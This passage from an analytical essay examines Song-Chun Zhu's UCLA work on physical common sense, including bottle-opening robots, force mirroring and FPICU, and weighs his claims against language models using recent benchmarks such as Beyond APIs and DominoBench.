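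The researchers ran more than 300 trials on five bottles, two of which were not in the demonstrations. The table shows how often the robot opened each bottle, including when it took extra or wrong actions before succeeding.

| Bottle | Grammar only | Force only | Both | Both, with no extra or wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: push and twist, new | 30.4% | 17.4% | 60.9% | 8.7% |
| 2: pinch and twist | 11.2% | 11.8% | 35.2% | 17.6% |
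| 3: push and twist | 39.2% | 34.8% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| 4: push and twist, new | 56.5% | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% |
| 5: no lock | 65.2% | 21.8% | 78.3% | 60.9% |

Combining the two sources helped with every bottle, and the robot did well on one of the new ones. Most of its successes with locked bottles were messy, though, as the last column shows. The pinch cap was hardest because the planner had no information about the bottle until the gripper touched it, and the robot tried pinching first only about 15% of the time. Edmonds and colleagues report that whenever it pinched first, it opened the bottle without a mistake. A program that recognized the cap by its appearance would therefore have fixed most of this failure, even though the project is about what appearance leaves out.

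Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, improved how the planner combines force and the grammar, and trained it on 64 demonstrations with three bottles. The robot tried each of five bottles 31 times. The combined planner again did significantly better than either part alone, and the two parts did not differ significantly from each other. Force alone did much worse on new bottles than on familiar ones, but the grammar alone did not.

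They also tested whether explanations made people trust the robot. The 150 participants, all students, watched the same two videos, one of the robot opening a bottle and one of it failing to. Some also saw a live display of its planned steps, its force readings or both, and others read a written summary afterwards. The average trust rating, out of 100, was 71.7 with no explanation, 81.9 with the planned steps and 82.6 with both displays. Neither the force readings alone nor the summary made a significant difference. The robot behaved identically in every group, so higher trust is not a benefit in itself. A more encouraging result is that people who had seen the planned steps later predicted 64% of the robot's actions correctly, compared with 48% for those who had seen no explanation.

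For both planners, researchers had to label the human actions and pair each with a hand-designed robot action. The team acknowledges in the *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019) that the grammar can put known actions into new sequences but cannot discover new actions.

### Copying the effect instead of the motion

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mirroring without Overimitation*, removed the hand-made pairing. Psychologists use "overimitation" to describe children's habit of copying an adult's pointless steps, even in situations where chimpanzees skip them. A robot that retraces a person's hand movements has a similar problem, and it may also fail at the step that matters, as the two-fingered gripper did with the hammer.

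Their method starts with ten recorded human attempts. The program projects the forces from the glove onto a 3D model of the bottle and sorts them into types, 21 in the example shown. It then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to link each type of force to the change it causes in the lid's distance and angle from the bottle. A grammar arranges these changes into a plan. The plan therefore specifies which forces should act on the bottle and what should happen to the lid, but not how fingers should move.

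To carry out the plan, the robot has ten basic actions: moving in six directions, rotating either way, and opening or closing the gripper. A simulator calculates how each action would press on the bottle, using the finite element method, as in the chair study. The program picks the action whose pattern of force is closest to the human one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

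P(v) is the share of the human's force at point v on the bottle, and Q(v) is the share of the robot's. The divergence is 0 when the two patterns match. In an invented example with only two points, a person puts 80% of the force on the top of the lid and 20% on the side. Moving the gripper down would give 90% and 10%, a divergence of about 0.04 (with natural logarithms). Closing the gripper would give 10% and 90%, a divergence of about 1.36, so the robot moves down.

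The formula compares shares of force, so it ignores how hard anyone pushes. Doubling the robot's force at both points would leave the divergence at 0.04. The method copies where the force acts, and whether the push is strong enough to release the lock depends on how the researchers set up the robot's actions.

Liu and colleagues compared mirroring with a robot that followed the path of the human hand.

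| Bottle | Copying the path | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lock, used for training | 38.5% | 69.2% |
| Same type of lock, different shape and size | 30.8% | 53.8% |
| No lock | 76.9% | 73.1% |

Mirroring did much better than path-copying where the hidden push mattered, and about the same on the unlocked bottle. The percentages would fit 26 attempts per bottle, which would make the difference on the unlocked bottle a single attempt. The path-copying robot lacked the force data, the grammar and the simulator, so the comparison cannot separate their contributions. But the pattern across the bottles suggests that force was the important part, since a generally better planner should have helped with the unlocked bottle too. In one run on that bottle, the robot's plan left out the downward push and the lid still came off.

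## From these experiments to the claim that intelligence needs more than pattern recognition

In autumn 2017, while his students were teaching a robot to open medicine bottles, Song-Chun Zhu argued in a long Chinese essay that much of artificial intelligence was heading the wrong way. He complained that researchers were competing for higher scores on shared datasets and had stopped asking what a scene means. He thought the biggest obstacle was a lack of physical and social common sense. He used the nut-cracking and chair programs as examples of a better approach, and a bird as the model of the intelligence he wanted to build.

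### The crow and the parrot

Researchers filmed a wild crow in a Japanese city. It could not crack a nut by dropping it, so it left the nut on the road for cars to run over. Eating in traffic was dangerous, so the crow moved to a wire above a pedestrian crossing, dropped the nut there, and walked out to eat when the lights had stopped the cars. A parrot, by contrast, can repeat a sentence without connecting the words to anything in the world. Zhu classed the chatbots of 2017 with the parrot. He wrote that the crow had worked out its method from few observations and without labelled examples, using a brain that runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts.

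The film is weak evidence for this conclusion because it shows a crow that already knows what to do. We can't tell how many nuts the crow lost before it succeeded, whether it copied other crows, or whether it understands traffic lights or just waits until the cars stop.

In their 2020 review, *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu and colleagues cite a better example. New Caledonian crows bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. A straight wire does not look like a hook, so matching its appearance to a familiar tool would not have helped. The review uses the experiment to argue that some animals reason about what a tool does. But New Caledonian crows habitually make tools, so an inherited habit might explain part of their success. Zhu and colleagues therefore also cite the rook, a relative that uses tools in the laboratory but not in the wild,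 which suggests a more general ability.

In the 2017 essay, Zhu raised an objection to his own example. A crow is born with a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution, and natural selection could count as learning from an enormous amount of data. He conceded the point, but replied that AI research usually concerns the much shorter period of an individual's learning. This narrows his claim to saying that an animal can learn from a few examples if it starts with the right structure. Engineers might still get that structure either by designing it or by training a system on a great deal of data.

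### Common sense as dark matter

The review has twelve authors, including Joshua Tenenbaum, who studies human cognition at MIT. They name five kinds of common sense that a vision system needs: functionality, physics, intent, causality and utility (FPICU). They call these the "dark matter" of vision because cosmologists also infer most of the universe from its effects on the part they can see. In his essay, Zhu also borrowed cosmology's proportions, though only as a metaphor, attributing 5% of understanding to the image and 95% to imagination and reasoning.

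"Darkness" is a matter of degree. A human face is easy to recognise by its appearance, a chair is harder, and the water inside a kettle may not be visible at all. One UCLA program looked for objects such as food trucks and vending machines in surveillance video too blurred to show them clearly. It was based on the assumption that people take the shortest available path to something they want, and it used where they walked to locate the objects and infer their function.

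Zhu and colleagues contrast two ways of building AI. "Big data for small tasks" means using a huge dataset to train a classifier for one narrow job. "Small data for big tasks" means one system that solves many kinds of problem from little training data. Their case for the change, together with Zhu's later claims about AI, comes down to this argument:

1. Understanding a scene depends on facts that are not in the pixels.
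2. Systems trained on labelled examples do not acquire those facts.
3. Explicit models of physics and function supply them from little data.
4. Therefore, scaling up data-driven systems is not enough for intelligence.

### What the pixels leave out

The stability papers support the claim about pixels, since a depth image doesn't directly record which objects would fall if someone bumped into them. The glove experiments support it more strongly because they measured forces that a camera cannot record.

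These are different kinds of hidden fact, though. Anyone who knows about dogs, glass and gravity can infer the hidden fact from the review's picture of a dog on a glass table. The video of the bottle may not contain enough information for anyone to do the same, and the solution was to add another sensor. More sensors would help a data-driven system too, and the UCLA robot itself used a neural network to predict its next action from what its gripper sensed.

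So the claim about pixels is true, and a system must bring knowledge to the image. But this isn't an argument against learning from data, because the claim doesn't specify how the system gets that knowledge.

### Whether training can supply it

The review's most direct evidence against trained systems comes from virtual escape rooms built by Mark Edmonds and colleagues. A player pushes or pulls levers to unlock a door and has to find every sequence that works. In the next room the levers are in different places, but the same abstract rules connect them to the lock. The last room has a fourth lever.

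People came close to the best possible performance, and what they learned in the earlier rooms helped them do better in the last one. Most of the deep reinforcement-learning programs did worse after practising on three levers than if they had started fresh, and only one program benefited from the practice.

This is good evidence that the programs had not learned the rule behind the rooms. But the human players had years of experience with doors and levers, while the programs began with none. The programs also learned from rewards, not labelled examples. The experiment shows a weakness of those algorithms at that time, but it doesn't show that no trained system could learn such a rule.

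Other work from the same period shows that networks can learn some hidden physical facts. Du and colleagues, whose scene parser appeared earlier, trained a network to favour stable arrangements. In *Use the Force, Luke!* (2020), Kiana Ehsani and colleagues trained one to estimate the forces a hand applies to an object in a video. They applied the predicted forces to a model of the object in a physics simulator and trained the network to predict forces that reproduced the motion in the video.

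Both projects used a physics simulator to train their networks, so they do not show that video alone is enough. They do undermine the idea that one must choose between explicit physics and learning, because a network can learn from a simulator and then work without it. Zhu and colleagues object to this kind of result on principle. They want a physical model that the system represents explicitly and can use for any task, and they criticise end-to-end networks for leaving such knowledge "baked" into their weights. They are right to object if a network's knowledge works only for the task it was trained on, but if it carries over to new tasks, it is less clear why the form matters, except that people can inspect and correct an explicit model more easily.

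### How much data the explicit models save

The tool program is the laboratory's best case for explicit models, since it learned from one video which physical quantity mattered and then applied that knowledge to stones. The review also discusses a study of containers by Liang and colleagues, who simulated the physics to decide whether an object is a container and how many things it would hold. Their method beat methods based on appearance and shape features.

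Research on people provides similar evidence. In one model of how we judge a tower of blocks, the mind works like a rough version of a video game's physics engine. The model picks possible values for the blocks' uncertain properties, simulates what happens next, and repeats this with other values. It estimates the tower's stability as the share of runs in which the tower stays up. Zhu and colleagues report that this model fits human judgements in five different tasks and also reproduces some human errors. These results are a good reason to think that simulation is one way to get physical common sense, but not that it is the only way.

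The saving in data is smaller than the slogan suggests. The tool program already had most of what it needed before it was given its single video. The laboratory's later programs for reconstructing rooms used neural networks to read the photograph, and Chen and colleagues also used a large collection of video-game frames for training. These programs combine explicit structure with large-scale learning. They support the claim that structure helps, which is weaker than the claim that small data is enough.

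### From utility to inner values

The chair study ranked seats by utility. In the review, "utility" has the economist's meaning, so an observer can construct a utility function from a person's choices even if the person has never thought about it. The function describes behaviour and need not be anyone's motive.

In the 2017 essay, Zhu compared folding a shirt to climbing a hill, with the crumpled shirt in the valley and the folded shirt at the top. Each useful action moves the shirt uphill, so a robot that learned the shape of the hill from demonstrations could fold other shirts. He then applied the idea to living things. Evolution gives an animal needs such as food and safety, these needs give it tasks, and the tasks shape what it learns. On this view, intelligence has two sources: cause and effect in the physical world, and the values an animal is born with.

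By 2026, values had become central to his argument. In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 19 July, *朱松纯两万字演讲* ("Song-Chun Zhu's 20,000-character speech"), Zhu (2026) called intelligence subjective and internal. He said it consists of active exploration and creation driven by a system of inner values, rather than passively fitting outside data. In an interview there with Xiaojing (2026), *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* ("Song-Chun Zhu: Don't let 'Musk faith' lead China's AI industry astray"), he listed three requirements for artificial general intelligence (AGI): it must handle an unlimited range of tasks, set tasks for itself, and act on values that determine what it should and should not do.

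The chair study does not support the claim that a machine needs values of its own. The program only estimates the preferences of the people who sat down. It has no preference about chairs, and nobody tested whether giving it one would improve its judgement. Even if a machine should understand human values, concluding that it needs its own requires another premise, and the evidence for that premise comes mostly from animals.

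Zhu's definition of AGI includes choosing one's own tasks. This requirement has some merit, because a robot alone in a new building has to decide what is worth looking at, and it needs some ranking of outcomes to do so. But people can supply the goal, and a machine that pursues other people's goals well is still very useful. Under Zhu's definition, a system that solved every problem anyone gave it would still not qualify as AGI. Whether to call that system intelligent depends partly on how the word is defined.

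Zhu also wants the machine's values to agree with human values and social norms. One way to start would be to learn those values from people's choices, as the chair program did. The man with the armrests shows why this is difficult, since one choice fits several preferences.

### The charge against language models

In the speech, Zhu said that large language models are essentially statistical pattern-matching tools that lack real understanding, reasoning and causal cognition. He also rejected the idea that AGI will emerge from adding data, parameters and computing power. In the interview, he compared this to a student who gets many exam papers in advance but never builds a structure of knowledge. He accepts that the models are useful for conversation, writing and help with code.

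As Xiaojing points out, the leading American laboratories disagree and see plenty of room to improve model design, reasoning, and the combination of text with other kinds of input. Because these improvements go beyond scaling, showing that size is not enough would not show that these companies are on the wrong path.

The old slogan "big data for small tasks" also fits these models badly. It fairly described a program that was trained on a million photographs and could only name what was in them. A general model is trained on far more data, but it can write code, answer questions about a photograph and plan a repair. That is closer to big data for big tasks, a combination that neither of the review's two slogans covers.

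Later events have undermined Zhu's claim about reasoning more than his other claims. On 6 October 2026, less than three months after the speech, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). It came with a version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. If this still counts as pattern matching, then the term covers original mathematical reasoning and no longer describes a limit on what the models can do.

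Zhu could fairly reply that people chose the problem, and that a proof doesn't show whether the system understands a kitchen, which has to be tested separately.

### Physical problems for current models

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond APIs*, gave 13 models pictures of workshops, kitchens and similar places, and a job to do. Each model had to pick the necessary tools and put them in the right order. In the June results, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 21.0% of the 2,510 tasks completely right and GPT-5.2 got 10.7%. A human annotator got 38% overall and 75% on tasks they found highly familiar.

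Being able to name the tools was not enough to complete the jobs. Qwen3-VL-Plus did best at listing the tools in a scene, with a combined precision and recall score of 62.4%, but completed only 5.7% of the jobs. Gemini scored slightly lower on listing, at 58.7%, but completed almost four times as many jobs. The UCLA papers were about this gap between naming tools and using them.

But the test is limited evidence for Zhu's claim. The human score is also low, which suggests that many of the tasks require trade knowledge more than common sense. Gemini helped to write the tasks and check the answers, which may have given it an advantage. Newer models have come out since. Most importantly, Ma and colleagues count a functionally similar substitute as a mistake, and such substitutions made up 42% to 61% of the errors. The nut-cracking program was supposed to find substitutes, so its test was nearly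 the opposite of this one.

Two other benchmarks come closer to testing improvisation. *PhysToolBench* (2025) includes problems where the usual tool is missing and the model has to make one from the objects around it. It tests 32 models and reports a significant deficiency in their understanding of tools. *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) tests whether models can find new uses for objects, such as cutting the tape on a box with the serrated edge of a key. To solve that problem, a model has to notice the edge and work out what it could do to the tape, much as the UCLA program looked for a functional basis.

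The newest evidence on physical prediction comes from *DominoBench* (Ferrara, November 2026), which tested 30 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 models, on pictures of chain reactions. Someone pushes a ball, which sets off a series of ramps, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, and the model has to say which people the chain reaction will kill. The scenes come in pairs that differ in one measurement, such as the width of a counterweight, and this difference decides whether one particular person survives.

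Without help, the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were right about that person in at most 75% of scenes. Giving the same answer for both scenes in a pair would score 50%. The models got the full outcome right for both scenes in at most 40% of pairs. When Ferrara wrote out the deciding calculation and the quantities it needed, but not the answer, accuracy on the deciding person rose to between 80% and 92%.

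On a subset of the scenes, replacing the picture with exact coordinates improved the unaided scores of the Claude 5.5 models by 6 points at most, so misreading the pictures does not explain the errors. The models could usually apply the physics when they were given the calculation, but they often failed to produce the calculation themselves. Some of this help was substantial, since it included speeds that a still picture doesn't show and that a model would otherwise have to work out from the earlier steps.

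This partly supports Zhu. A model can describe a plausible chain reaction and still fail to predict how it ends. But a small change can alter the outcome in these scenes, and many people would struggle to tell by eye whether a slightly wider counterweight holds up a seesaw. Simpler tests give a clearer comparison with people, and Ferrara cites work in which multimodal models were worse than humans at judging the stability of block towers. He also notes that video generators still produce physically wrong outcomes.

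The models in DominoBench could not use tools while answering. A model that can write and run code could build a small simulation of the scene, combining learned knowledge with explicit physics. Such a system would support Zhu's view that explicit models are useful, but engineers would have less need to build them in by hand.

### The review's own standard

Zhu and colleagues propose a test for common sense in AI. An agent should be able to do the same task with different objects, instructions and surroundings, and should quickly adapt what it has learned to entirely new tasks.

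The UCLA programs meet part of this standard, since the tool program and the mirroring robot both coped with some new objects. But none of the programs could move to an entirely new task. The chair program, for example, cannot choose a hammer. Each program uses a small amount of data for a small task.

General models, by contrast, come much closer to the breadth that the review asks for. Ma and colleagues did not train their models for the tool tasks, and the same models can attempt thousands of unrelated jobs. But general models are worse at keeping their answers right when the details change. The paired scenes in DominoBench test this almost directly, and even the best models usually failed to get both scenes in a pair right.

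Zhu's current group in Beijing has built an agent called TongTong, which is supposed to understand its surroundings and set its own tasks. Xiaojing reports that, by the team's own measure, some of its abilities have reached the level of a five- or six-year-old child. Results on the same tool and domino problems would make TongTong easier to compare with general models.

The review is more cautious about its programme than Zhu's recent speeches are. It says its positions are "not intended to serve as the solution" for cognitive AI, and it lists other things as essential, including realistic simulation, communication and morality. It presents FPICU as a set of neglected problems, and one can agree that they are neglected without accepting that large trained models will fail to solve them.
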